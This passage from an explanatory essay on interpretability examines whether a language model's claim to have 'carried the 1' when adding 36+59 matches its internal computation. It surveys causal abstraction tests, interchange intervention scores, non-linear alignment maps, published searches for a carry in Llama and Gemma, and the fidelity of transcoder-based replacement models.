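Another result is weaker evidence against the carry model. Suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 spread Haiku's predictions over a range of about five numbers. Under the carry model, knowing that A+B=8 without the ones sum would narrow the total only to between 80 and 98, which is 19 possibilities. The smaller range suggests that something other than the ones sum was constraining the total quite closely. However, the suppression may have been incomplete, leaving some information about the ones digits.

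These results make it unlikely that Haiku's 9 depends on a carry sent through the ones path that the researchers traced. They don't rule out a carry somewhere else. The size path takes both numbers as input, including their ones digits, and might contain its own carry, which suppressing the ones path would not affect. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on a model's outputs as the most important check on their graphs, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the effects on features. For addition, the outputs don't distinguish between the rival accounts, so the case against the carry depends on the effects on features.

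### Scoring many swaps

A single swap on a single sum could give 83 or 93 for reasons peculiar to those numbers, so a proper test would use many swaps on many sums. Some swaps will probably fail even if the simple model is basically right, and one failure is enough to rule out exact abstraction.

Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which scores how similar the state the simple model predicts is to the translated state of the network across a set of interventions. If the score is above a cut-off, the simple model counts as an approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses the similarity measure, which interventions to try and how often, how to summarise the results (usually by an average), and the cut-off, so a score means little unless the reader knows these choices.

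Their example compares ordinary addition, with the sum rounded down to a whole ten, to a cruder model that adds only the whole tens in each number. For 36+59, the true sum rounds down to 90, but the cruder model adds 30 and 50 to get 80. The cruder model is 10 too low when the ones digits carry and exactly right when they don't. They measure the average distance between the two results, which is 4.5 because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits carry.

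The usual score for swaps is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the simple model's prediction ÷ all swaps tried

IIA measures only the final output, so it doesn't directly check the intermediate variables. It also depends heavily on which swaps the researcher tries. If the source is always the same as the base, every swap replaces activity with itself, and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy. Haiku would then score 100% against the carry model and every other correct method of adding, and the score would give no evidence about its internal steps.

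Random swaps are better, but they still give a high score to a network in which nothing responds to a carry. Such a network could always keep the tens digit of the base sum and take only the last digit from the source. It would agree with the carry model whenever the base and source pairs both carry or both don't. If the researcher picks the pairs at random, both carry in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of swaps and neither carries in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%, so the network's IIA would be 50.5%. Like the swap predictions, this baseline is a calculation, not a published measurement.

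The baseline is higher still for a network that picks the number nearest to its size estimate. If it adds two-digit numbers, its estimate is exactly the base sum, and it always chooses the lower number in a tie, it agrees with the carry model on 60% of random swaps. The extra agreement comes partly from swaps between ones sums that are close together but on opposite sides of 10. For example, the base 35+56 has a ones sum of 11 and a total of 91. When the researcher inserts a ones pair with a sum of 9, the carry model predicts 89, which is also the number ending in 9 nearest to 91.

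A network that never carries could therefore have an IIA of 60% for the carry model, so the score doesn't measure how often a network carries. Scoring only the swaps that change the carry, which are 49.5% of random swaps, gives 0% to the network that keeps its tens digit and still gives 100% to a network that runs the carry model. The network that picks the nearest number would score about 34%, so the test should also require the two ones sums to differ by more than 5. Replacing 6+9 with 1+2 meets both conditions, because the sums are 15 and 3. If the network's estimate is rough, the gap should be wider to allow for the error.

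An open question is how far below 100% the score can fall before the account is false. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that a simple algorithm describes nearly but not perfectly. Strictly, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes its mistakes. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may nevertheless explain more, for example if the larger system treats the departures as errors and tends to correct them. Using the simpler algorithm also lets us say that part of the network has misrepresented something, which is hard to say if every mistake is part of the algorithm.

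We naturally reason the same way about people. Someone who adds in columns and occasionally forgets to carry is still adding in columns, and their mistakes are typical of that method. If Haiku carries, its mistakes should likewise match its internal activity. When the activity aligned with C wrongly has the value for 0 on a sum that carries, the answer should be exactly ten too low.

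## Ruling out matches that prove too little

Swaps that remove a carry might change the answer from 95 to 85 and work just as well on other sums. They would still be weak evidence for Haiku's account if the search that found them would also have succeeded for a false account, or in a network that cannot add. Philosophers worried about such uninformative matches long before anyone could look inside a language model.

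### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

On one early view, a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states, so that each step of one matches a step of the other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too easy to meet, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. For example, a rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different state each minute. We can label its state in the first minute "6+9=15", in the second "carry the 1", in the third "3+5+1=9" and in the fourth "95". The rock then meets the condition for adding 36 and 59 by the school method. With different labels, it would meet the condition for any other four-step computation.

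David Chalmers replied that the mapping has to cover what the system would have done as well as what it did. Something that adds 36 and 59 by carrying would have gone through different states if it had received 31 and 52, and the labels on the rock don't cover that case. Chalmers also required the system to have a separate part for each component of the computation, and these parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this requirement too, because each step is matched to a state of the whole rock, and no part of the rock stands for the carry.

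Interchange interventions meet both of Chalmers's demands because they target separate parts of the network and create situations that would not otherwise occur. A rock would fail a test based on them. But Geiger and colleagues point out that a recent theorem about neural networks amounts to an even stronger version of Putnam's argument.

### When the alignment map can be anything

The rotation that revealed the algorithm for comparing pairs of shapes is a linear map, which only scales the neurons' activity and adds it together. Most researchers use maps of this kind, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network,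 as far as interchange interventions can tell, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activity in a layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with something left over in each layer.
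- The network solves the task.

A large model that adds two-digit numbers correctly probably comes close to meeting all five conditions. The need for room rules out a few accounts, such as counting up from 36, which takes 59 steps in a row and would need about as many layers. But "I added 60 and took away 1" needs only two steps, so the theorem would apply to both that account and "I carried the 1".

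The proof's construction shows why such a match is uninformative. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, so a complicated enough function can recover the input from that pattern. It can then encode the input in each of its new variables, including the one assigned to the carry. That variable gives the right carry for every sum, even if the network never computed one.

Matching the carry model under swaps takes one more step. Putting the carry from 31+52 into 36+59 creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, so whoever builds the map can choose which activity it corresponds to. The carry model would give 85 for this combination, so they find an unused pattern of activity that makes the network output 85 and map the combination to that pattern. Doing this for every combination produces a perfect score, even though the carrying happens entirely inside the map and the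 network only needs to be able to output the required answers.

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and say that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms, because each map gives a researcher full control over the output. But they argue that not every true claim of this sort is explanatory. This gives Haiku's account little support, because it would be true only in a sense that also makes "I added 60 and took away 1" true.

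### Perfect matches in untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and measured their interchange intervention accuracy. They used a reversible neural network for the complex maps.

The researchers began with a version of the task of comparing two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers of a small trained network but fitted the third layer much worse. With complex maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. Someone who used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer contains the two checks. The researchers then fitted maps to untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps scored over 80%, where random guessing would score about 50%.

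The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers tested openly available Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a complex map, this algorithm reached 100% in untrained models of every size, although they could not do the task at all. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

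One possible control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy also scores 100%, the trained network's score is not evidence that it uses the algorithm. The control requires a second search, and its score is hard to subtract as a baseline, because the two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training made these models' activity harder for the map to use. The control can therefore show that a map is too powerful, but not whether the trained network runs the algorithm.

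Testing the map on new inputs works better, provided the inputs don't reuse details such as names from the training data. Sutter and colleagues had always tested their maps on sentences that were not in the training data but contained the same names, and the maps for random networks passed. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a match in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the complex map still scored 100% and the linear map scored fairly high.

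Choosing which sums to hold back can be difficult. There are only 100 pairs of ones digits, so a map could memorise which of them carry and then pass a test on new sums made from the same pairs. A fairer test would hold back whole pairs, but a network that does carry could still fail it. Haiku seems to have separate lookup-table features for different pairs. If its carry were spread over features like these, a map fitted without the pair 6 and 9 might miss the carry when that pair came up.

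### Simple maps and dormant pathways

Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the construction in the proof because a rotation cannot store a separate answer for every combination. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. This makes the linear map seem more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

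However, a linear map could miss a real carry. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model, but most researchers have searched only with linear maps and so would probably have missed one.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for interventions on a subspace, meaning one or a few directions in a layer's activity. Such an intervention can change the output as if it had changed a feature's value, when it has actually activated a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

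A made-up network with two units shows how this can happen. The first unit is 1 when the ones digits carry and 0 when they don't, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second unit is always 0 in normal use, although a negative value would lower the tens digit by one. Neither unit performs the carry. The units are (1, 0) for 36+59 and (0, 0) for 31+52.

Suppose the researcher swaps activity along the diagonal between the two units, with 36+59 as the base and 31+52 as the source. The base's activity along that diagonal is (0.5, 0.5) and the source's is (0, 0), so the swap leaves (0.5, −0.5). The second unit is now negative, so the tens digit drops and the network answers 85, as the carry model predicts. The reverse swap also works if a positive value in the second unit raises the tens digit. Swapping either unit by itself would have left the answer at 95, so testing the units separately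 exposes the illusion. This is harder in a real network, because the researcher must first find out which directions affect the later layers.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point to another argument in the reply, that an explanation found in this way still allows researchers to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the explanation's purpose resolves the dispute. The two sides were not very far apart. Makelov and colleagues never claimed that subspace interventions are unfit for interpretability, only that they need additional evidence, and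 Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the method for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't support Haiku's account, which is about what happened when nobody was interfering. In the two-unit example, the second unit stayed at 0 while the network produced 95, so it cannot have made the tens digit 9.

*Parasite Features* (2026) makes the worry more general by giving conditions under which linear maps can find "parasites", features that imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated things. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper notes that finding a parasite does not show that the real variable is absent, since the network might store it non-linearly, and encourages researchers to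 try more expressive maps when simple ones fail. Those maps need harder tests, because they can fit more things by accident.

### Inputs too narrow to tell causes apart

A match can be empty even if the map is as simple as possible. Consider a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It copies the first input to a middle unit and then copies the middle unit to the output. It also copies the second input to another unit, which has no outgoing connections, so only the first input affects the output.

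The candidate description is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. A researcher aligns the first variable with the network's *second* input, the middle variable with the middle unit, and the last with the output. They test the description only on equal inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it passes every test. For (0, 0), both the chain and the network give 0. If the researcher sets the middle variable and the middle unit to 1, both give 1. By the usual standard, the chain is a valid abstraction of the network on these inputs, although it implies that the second input causes the output.

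The error appears only when the inputs differ. For (1, 0), the network outputs 1 because its first input is 1, but the chain starts from the second input and predicts 0.

One could defend the chain as correct as long as the inputs stay equal, since it predicts everything that happens on those inputs, including the results of interventions on the middle unit. Geiger and colleagues say that if we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, it is hard to see what more we could ask for, but that we are almost never in this situation. A stricter reply is that the chain was wrong about the cause even when the inputs were equal, and the new input only revealed the error. This reply seems right for Haiku's account, because "I carried the 1" is about a single sum, and if the test covered only that sum, almost any description that ends in 95 would pass.

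The same thing could happen in a badly designed test for a carry. Suppose a researcher used only doubles, such as 33+33 and 36+36. A double carries exactly when its ones digit is 5 or more, so activity that represents "the first number ends in 5 or more" would track the carry perfectly, and so would activity that represents the same thing about the second number. Sums of two different numbers can distinguish these signals from a real carry. In 36+51, the first number ends in 6 but the ones digits add up to only 7, so a network that used the first signal as its carry would answer 97 instead of 87. In 36+54, the second number ends in 4 but the ones digits add up to 10, so a network that used the second signal would answer 80 instead of 90.

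The remedy is to widen the range of inputs until the possible causes predict different results. But a wide enough range can include inputs where a description that is true of ordinary cases fails. A model might carry digits when adding two-digit numbers and use another method for twelve-digit ones, and it would be unfair to call its account of 36+59 false for that reason. It is better to state the range of inputs as part of the claim.

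A description is also more useful if it holds for inputs other than those used to find it. Geiger and colleagues cite research on tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers, with variants that give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Using linear maps to find the relevant variables helped the researchers predict how models would do on such variants. If a network's supposed carry exists only for the sums used to find it, we have no reason to expect it to help us predict anything about other sums.

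### Several algorithms in one small network

Even with suitable maps and inputs, a rival algorithm might match the network equally well. Méloux and colleagues tested how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

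One search listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, and found 85 that did so perfectly. The units in each circuit could be interpreted as logical steps in 535.8 ways on average, giving about 45,500 interpretations in total. The other search started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that matched it under interchange interventions. It tried only two of the 56 possible algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two.

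The problem for Haiku's account is smaller than these numbers suggest. Many of the matches differ only in where they locate an algorithm, and the account doesn't specify where the carry is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also notes that there can be several alignment maps between one algorithm and one network, which is harmless if we only want to know whether the network uses that algorithm. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms both got perfect scores. If the carry model and the two-path model both got perfect scores for Haiku, the result would give no reason to believe the account over its rival.

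XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added random noise, so the algorithms had few opportunities to disagree. Addition offers many more. Méloux and colleagues also found that training networks on more logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, and a language model has far more than four. But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. The second search found exactly one explanation for fewer than 2% of the networks.

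They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so we don't know which of these effects is stronger there. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since even in the small networks this didn't narrow the choices to one.

The best remedy is to compare the account with rival accounts on tests where they predict different results. But someone has to think of the rivals, and Méloux and colleagues say there is no systematic way to do this. Even if a carry model fits the results better than the two-path model, an algorithm that nobody has proposed could fit them better still.

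According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), three further safeguards reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't remove it. Different variables should correspond to separate parts of the network. The test should penalise maps that leave out causes that matter. And researchers should intervene on several variables at once, because variables that pass when tested alone can fail in combination.

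A double swap on 36+59 shows what the last of these could add. The researcher takes the last digit, 8, from 49+49 and the carry, 0, from 31+52, so the carry model predicts 88. But 49+49 does carry, so if the activity aligned with the last digit also brings a carry with it, the answer might be 98.

### What the defender has to name in advance

Each of these empty matches relies on choices that a researcher can make after seeing the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. For a model's account of itself, this means making those choices before the test. Anyone defending Haiku's account should specify the map, including which layer and token position it applies to and how complex it may be. They should also specify the inputs, including which pairs of ones digits they will hold back and how long the numbers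 can get.

The carry model then has to predict Haiku's output better than a named rival on swaps where the two disagree. For example, one swap should give 83 if Haiku carries and 93 if it follows the two-path model. The same kind of map should also fail on an untrained copy of the network. A critic who says that Haiku does not carry should also name the maps and inputs tested, because a search that uses only rotations could miss a carry that Haiku stores non-linearly.

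## Whether models that add contain a carry

The nearest published search of this kind is in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods find particular variables, including a carry, inside open language models. They fixed in advance the inputs, the scoring and the causal model, which is essentially the carry model.

### The search in Llama and Gemma

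Mueller and colleagues looked for this carry in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and Google's smaller Gemma-2 2B. The sums used one- or two-digit numbers and came in six wordings, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". Llama got 96% of a test set right and Gemma got 65%. The researchers discarded the sums that a model got wrong. In each layer, they examined the activity at the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. If the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47, a successful swap of the carry makes the model answer 32 instead of 42.

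They compared five ways of choosing what to swap. The crudest swaps all the activity at one position in one layer. Three others learn which parts to swap, choosing among single neurons, the directions along which activity varies most (principal components), or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The fifth, distributed alignment search, is the rotation method from the shapes task. Here it learns 16 new directions that make the swaps match the causal model as closely as possible. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the output the carry model predicts.

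| What the method swaps | Llama, average over layers | Llama, best layer | Gemma, average over layers | Gemma, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activity at one position | 35 | 45 | 29 | 35 |
| Chosen neurons | 47 | 58 | 33 | 43 |
| Chosen principal components | 37 | 56 | 32 | 44 |
| Chosen autoencoder features | 38 | 55 | 32 | 44 |
| Learned directions | 54 | 65 | 31 | 35 |

These scores depend on how the researchers paired the sums. In half of the pairs, the source was a random sum. In the other half, it differed from the base mainly in whether it carried, as with 17+75 and 11+71. A swap that changed nothing would score about 25%, because it would be right only for the random pairs whose carries happened to match, which is roughly half of them.

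Another shortcut, copying the source's answer, would score higher. Removing the carry from 17+75=92 should give 82, which is also the answer to the source sum, 11+71. If the other pairs in that half are built the same way, copying would be right on nearly all of them and wrong on nearly all the random ones, for a score of about 50%. (Both baselines are calculations, not figures from the benchmark.) Every Gemma score lies between 25% and 50%, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance.

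Llama's 65% is higher, but the researchers see only "faint signs of success" in it. With the specially built pairs, the learned directions seemed to locate a carry at the last token, in the middle layers. The researchers think these directions probably held the tens digit of the answer, which in those pairs changes exactly when the carry does. With random pairs, the match failed completely.

The same methods did find other variables. In multiple-choice questions, for example, learned directions captured the position of the right answer with at least 84% accuracy in the best layer of every model tested. This suggests that the poor result for addition reflects how these models handle addition. Mueller and colleagues write that the models may have no carry, or may store it non-linearly. However, they searched only two token positions and did not tune the methods exhaustively.

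Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a later entrant to the benchmark improved on the original methods for finding variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps. A higher score for the carry would still need to be checked for empty matches, as a later experiment on Llama illustrates.

### A carry that researchers can switch but the model may not use

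*Parasite Features* uses the same task and the same Llama model, which gets over 99% of these sums right in the paper's setup. Rotations alone again failed to match the carry, but a map that could also stretch activity within two of the rotated dimensions succeeded. Swapping a single dimension then changed the answer by ten, as the carry model predicts, including on sums held back from training.

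The extra freedom matters because of what a swap does to the network's activity. For any linear map, swapping one dimension amounts to

new activity = base activity + (r · source − r · base) × w

where r is the direction in which the map reads a value and w is the direction in which it pushes the activity. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A stretched map can read in one direction and push in another. Suppose the reading is 1 for sums that carry and −1 for sums that don't, and that pushing activity two units backwards along w lowers any answer by ten. Putting 31+52 into 36+59 then gives a push of −1 − 1 = −2, and the network answers 85. But the map made the connection between the reading and the push, and the network may never do so.

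Three checks suggest that this happened in Llama. In the first, the researchers moved sums around in the two stretched dimensions. Sums that carry and sums that don't formed separate groups, but moving a sum from one group's region to the other's didn't change its answer. The answer changed only when the researchers moved the activity at right angles to the line between the groups. They contrast this with a case they consider genuine, in which a small model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. In that case, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produces its verb form.

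The second check was to train maps of the same kind to shift the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by ten. They did so with at least 96.6% accuracy, using the difference between carrying and non-carrying sums. One such map would turn 95 into 92 by "removing the carry". Nobody thinks Llama uses a rule like that to add, so the success of the map that shifts answers by ten is poor evidence for the carry rule.

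In the third check, the researchers deleted the two dimensions. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. About 45% of random sums involve a carry, so a model that relied on these dimensions for its carry should have failed far more often. The paper notes that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't rely on them. The researchers also ran the checks in layer 20 of the model's 32 layers, and the model could have used a carry in an earlier layer, leaving only a trace of it by layer 20.

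Llama's activity therefore differs between sums that carry and sums that don't, but nobody has shown that the model uses this difference to get the tens digit. A network that has worked out the last digit by any method already has enough information to determine whether the sum carried, because two ones digits carry exactly when the last digit of the sum is smaller than either of them. In 36+59, the final 5 is less than 6, whereas in 36+51 the final 7 is not.

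### Ways of adding that need no carry

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way that models could get the tens digit without carrying. The researchers studied several models from the Llama, Pythia and GPT families. They found the circuit that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on simple arithmetic, then examined its neurons one by one. Many of the important neurons each followed a simple rule. For example, a neuron might become active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and then raise the probability of answers that fit. The researchers sorted the neurons by type of rule and found that the types together explained most of the models' accuracy. They call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

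In a bag, each neuron adds some support to a set of answers, and the model gives the answer with the most support. The order doesn't matter, whereas the school method has to settle the carry before the tens digit. A bag could still contain something like a carry, such as a neuron that becomes active when both ones digits are large and supports answers with a higher tens digit. But that neuron would be one influence among many, so "I carried the 1" would be a misleading description of the whole computation.

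Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B represent numbers when adding numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, each number was represented roughly as a point on a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They propose that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the answer, and they tested this with interventions.

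Adding on a circle works like adding on a clock. The ten-hour clock, on which 6+9=5, gives the last digit of 36+59. On a clock with a hundred hours, 59 hours after 36 is 95. The hand reaches 95 because it moved by 59 as a whole, so nothing has to pass from the ones to the tens. In trigonometric terms, if each number is an angle, the network can get the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers:

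cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A carry corrects for adding numbers digit by digit, so a method that adds 36 and 59 without splitting them into digits doesn't need one.

Models may not always represent numbers as wholes. Levy and Geva (2025) argue that language models encode numbers digit by digit in base 10, and a model that also added digit by digit would need some equivalent of a carry. *Parasite Features* cites both of these studies as evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that a carry might be stored this way.

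### Where carries do appear

The best evidence for carries comes from small transformers trained only to do arithmetic. Quirke and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers of a fixed length and found that it processed the digits in parallel, with separate steps for adding each pair of digits and for working out whether the pair carries. It did badly on rare sums in which a carry has to pass through columns whose digits add up to 9. A later comparison of 29 accurate transformers found that all of them decided at each digit whether to carry, including models that handled these sums.

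These networks differ from Haiku in ways that make a carry more likely. They read and write numbers one digit at a time, so they have to produce the tens digit as a separate output. They are also trained on far more sums than a memorised table of whole numbers could cover. An account like Haiku's could describe such a network well, except that the network may work on several columns at once.

General-purpose models show something similar with longer numbers. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel and colleagues conclude from models' errors and tests of their internal activity that the models look only one column ahead for carries. This is a limitation because numbers are written from left to right, while carries travel from right to left. To write the first digit of 147+255, a model must already have worked out whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9,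 so that column carries only if the ones column does. The ones column does carry, which makes the answer 402, but a model that looked only at the tens column could not determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

When a sum has two numbers, a column can receive a carry of 0 or 1, so looking one column ahead fails only if the digits there add up to 9, which happens in 10% of random columns. With three numbers, the incoming carry can also be 2, so look-ahead fails when the digits' total ends in 8 or 9, which happens in 20% of columns. With four numbers, it fails in 30%. These rates fit Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the models do fairly well with two numbers and poorly with more.

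In two-digit sums such as 36+59, looking one column ahead is always enough to find the carry, because nothing lies to the right of the ones. A model that looks only one column ahead might therefore be said to carry in two-digit sums and still lack the general method taught at school. But errors and readable activity show only that a model has some information about the next column, not that it has a separate carry that researchers could change by itself. The attempts to find one in Llama and Gemma have used two-digit sums, where whole-number methods also work.

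### An account that is right for some sums

These results raise the possibility that a model computes a carry for some sums and not for others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) offer a way to score such cases in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They match a network with several simple causal models, each covering only some of the inputs, then measure how many inputs the combination explains and how accurately it predicts the effects of swaps on those inputs. In GPT-2, a small model that they trained further on two toy tasks, they could explain nearly all inputs only by accepting less accurate predictions.

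Whether Haiku's account is correct would then depend on whether Haiku carries when adding 36+59, not on whether it carries in general. If the carry model fitted 40% of sums very well, including 36+59, "I carried the 1" could be true for that sum but false for others.

The choice of inputs can also make a match uninformative. Suppose a researcher applied the carry model only to sums that carry. Every swap between two such sums would replace a carry of 1 with another 1, so the model would predict no change, and swapping activity unrelated to addition would match that prediction perfectly. Each group therefore has to contain both sums that carry and sums that don't. The grouping should also be based on something other than the score, such as the size of the numbers, or the researcher could just collect the swaps that happened to work.

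### What wrong answers could reveal

A model's mistakes could also help to separate the two methods, since a model that carries should sometimes fail to do so. But either method could produce an answer of 85 to 36+59. A model that carries would get 85 if it omitted the carry. The two-path model would get 85 if it estimated the sum at 88 instead of 92, because 85 is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 88. Both failures can leave the last digit correct and the answer wrong by exactly ten, but they differ in which sums go wrong and in which direction, as the table shows. These are predictions from the two causal models, not observed results.

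| What goes wrong | Sums affected | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a carry | Only sums that carry | Ten too low |
| The model carries when it shouldn't | Only sums that don't carry | Ten too high |
| The model misjudges the size | Both kinds | Ten too low or ten too high |

An answer of 77 to 36+51 would count against the carry account, because it is ten too low and 6+1 has no carry to miss. An answer of 105 to 36+59 would also count against it, because it is ten too high even though 6+9 does carry. The account would have good support if almost all of a model's ten-too-low errors fell on sums that carry, and almost all of its ten-too-high errors on sums that don't.

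Nobody has enough errors from a good model to run this test on short sums. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether published circuits reproduce models' mistakes. They left out addition because the benchmark's public test set contained only seven addition mistakes, and tested Llama on subtraction instead. A researcher could get more errors by using longer numbers or a weaker model, but either change might also alter how the model adds.

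Their results for other tasks suggest that circuits in general may reproduce a model's correct answers better than its errors. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Several circuits for this task agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap. In a set of hard science questions, 38.4% of the examples that the researchers used to find a circuit for Gemma were errors, yet a small circuit matched 80.3% of its correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The gaps arise partly because models tend to err on close calls, which are harder for a circuit to reproduce. When the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, some gaps shrank, but those in the name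 task remained.

Zhang and colleagues also restored parts of the network that the name circuit had left out. The circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. In many of the recovered errors, the object being given had influenced the choice of name. The original explanation left out this influence because it was built from the model's successes. The researchers corrected 107 of 137 answers by replacing a word like "bone" with "snack" in the activity that the restored parts passed on.

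The addition circuit in Haiku could have the same weakness, since the detailed graph is for a sum that the model got right. The bag of heuristics has been tested a little further on this point. According to Zhang and colleagues, Nikankin's group linked arithmetic failures to weaker support for the correct answer, which suggests that the models in that study tend to go wrong because too few heuristics favour the right number. A missed carry would instead make one particular wrong answer, ten too low, stand out.

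### How far a carry account could be right

The case for a carry is strongest for small networks that process digits separately and were trained only on arithmetic. If such a network could talk and said it carried the 1, it would probably be right. For large models adding long numbers, a vaguer account would be safer, such as "I checked whether the next column would carry". For two-digit sums, the evidence so far suggests that Llama-3.1 8B distinguishes sums that carry from those that don't, but doesn't use this distinction to compute the tens digit.

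None of these studies tested Haiku. The resemblance between its circuit and the heuristics in open models makes a carry only somewhat less likely, because models that differ in size or in how they split numbers into tokens may add differently. This evidence applies even less to newer models. The two studies from 2026 used open models released in 2024 or earlier, and a model trained much more on arithmetic since then could have learned a more regular method.

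## Ruling out errors of the replacement model

The direct evidence about how Haiku adds comes from attribution graphs, which describe an approximate copy of Haiku. If Haiku carries a 1 but the copy gets 95 some other way, the graph will contain no carry, and anyone who trusts it will wrongly call Haiku's account false. Anyone using the graph as evidence against the account therefore needs to know how the researchers built the copy, how well it matches Haiku, and what kinds of mistakes such copies make.

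### How researchers build the copy

Ameisen and colleagues kept Haiku's attention layers but replaced its other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with a cross-layer transcoder. They trained this separate network to predict the output of every MLP from a set of readable features.

Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer. An active feature can contribute to the predicted output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer, hence "cross-layer". The prediction for each MLP is the sum of these contributions.

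Training adjusts the features to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = Σ ‖predicted MLP output − true MLP output‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × activity × writing strength)

The first part, summed over the layers, is the reconstruction error. The second, summed over the features, is a sparsity penalty. A feature's writing strength is the overall size of the weights through which it contributes to the MLP outputs, and the researchers choose λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features, and λ sets how much each one adds to the penalty. This penalty makes the copy readable by keeping the number of active features small. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, but only about 235 were active on an average token.

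Neither part of the loss measures whether the transcoder arrives at its predictions by the same steps as the original. The researchers hoped that predicting every MLP separately, and not just the final answer, would keep the steps similar. This hope has some basis, since two sorting algorithms that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). But the sparsity penalty favours the steps that need the fewest active features, and the original may take different steps.

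### How accurate the copy is

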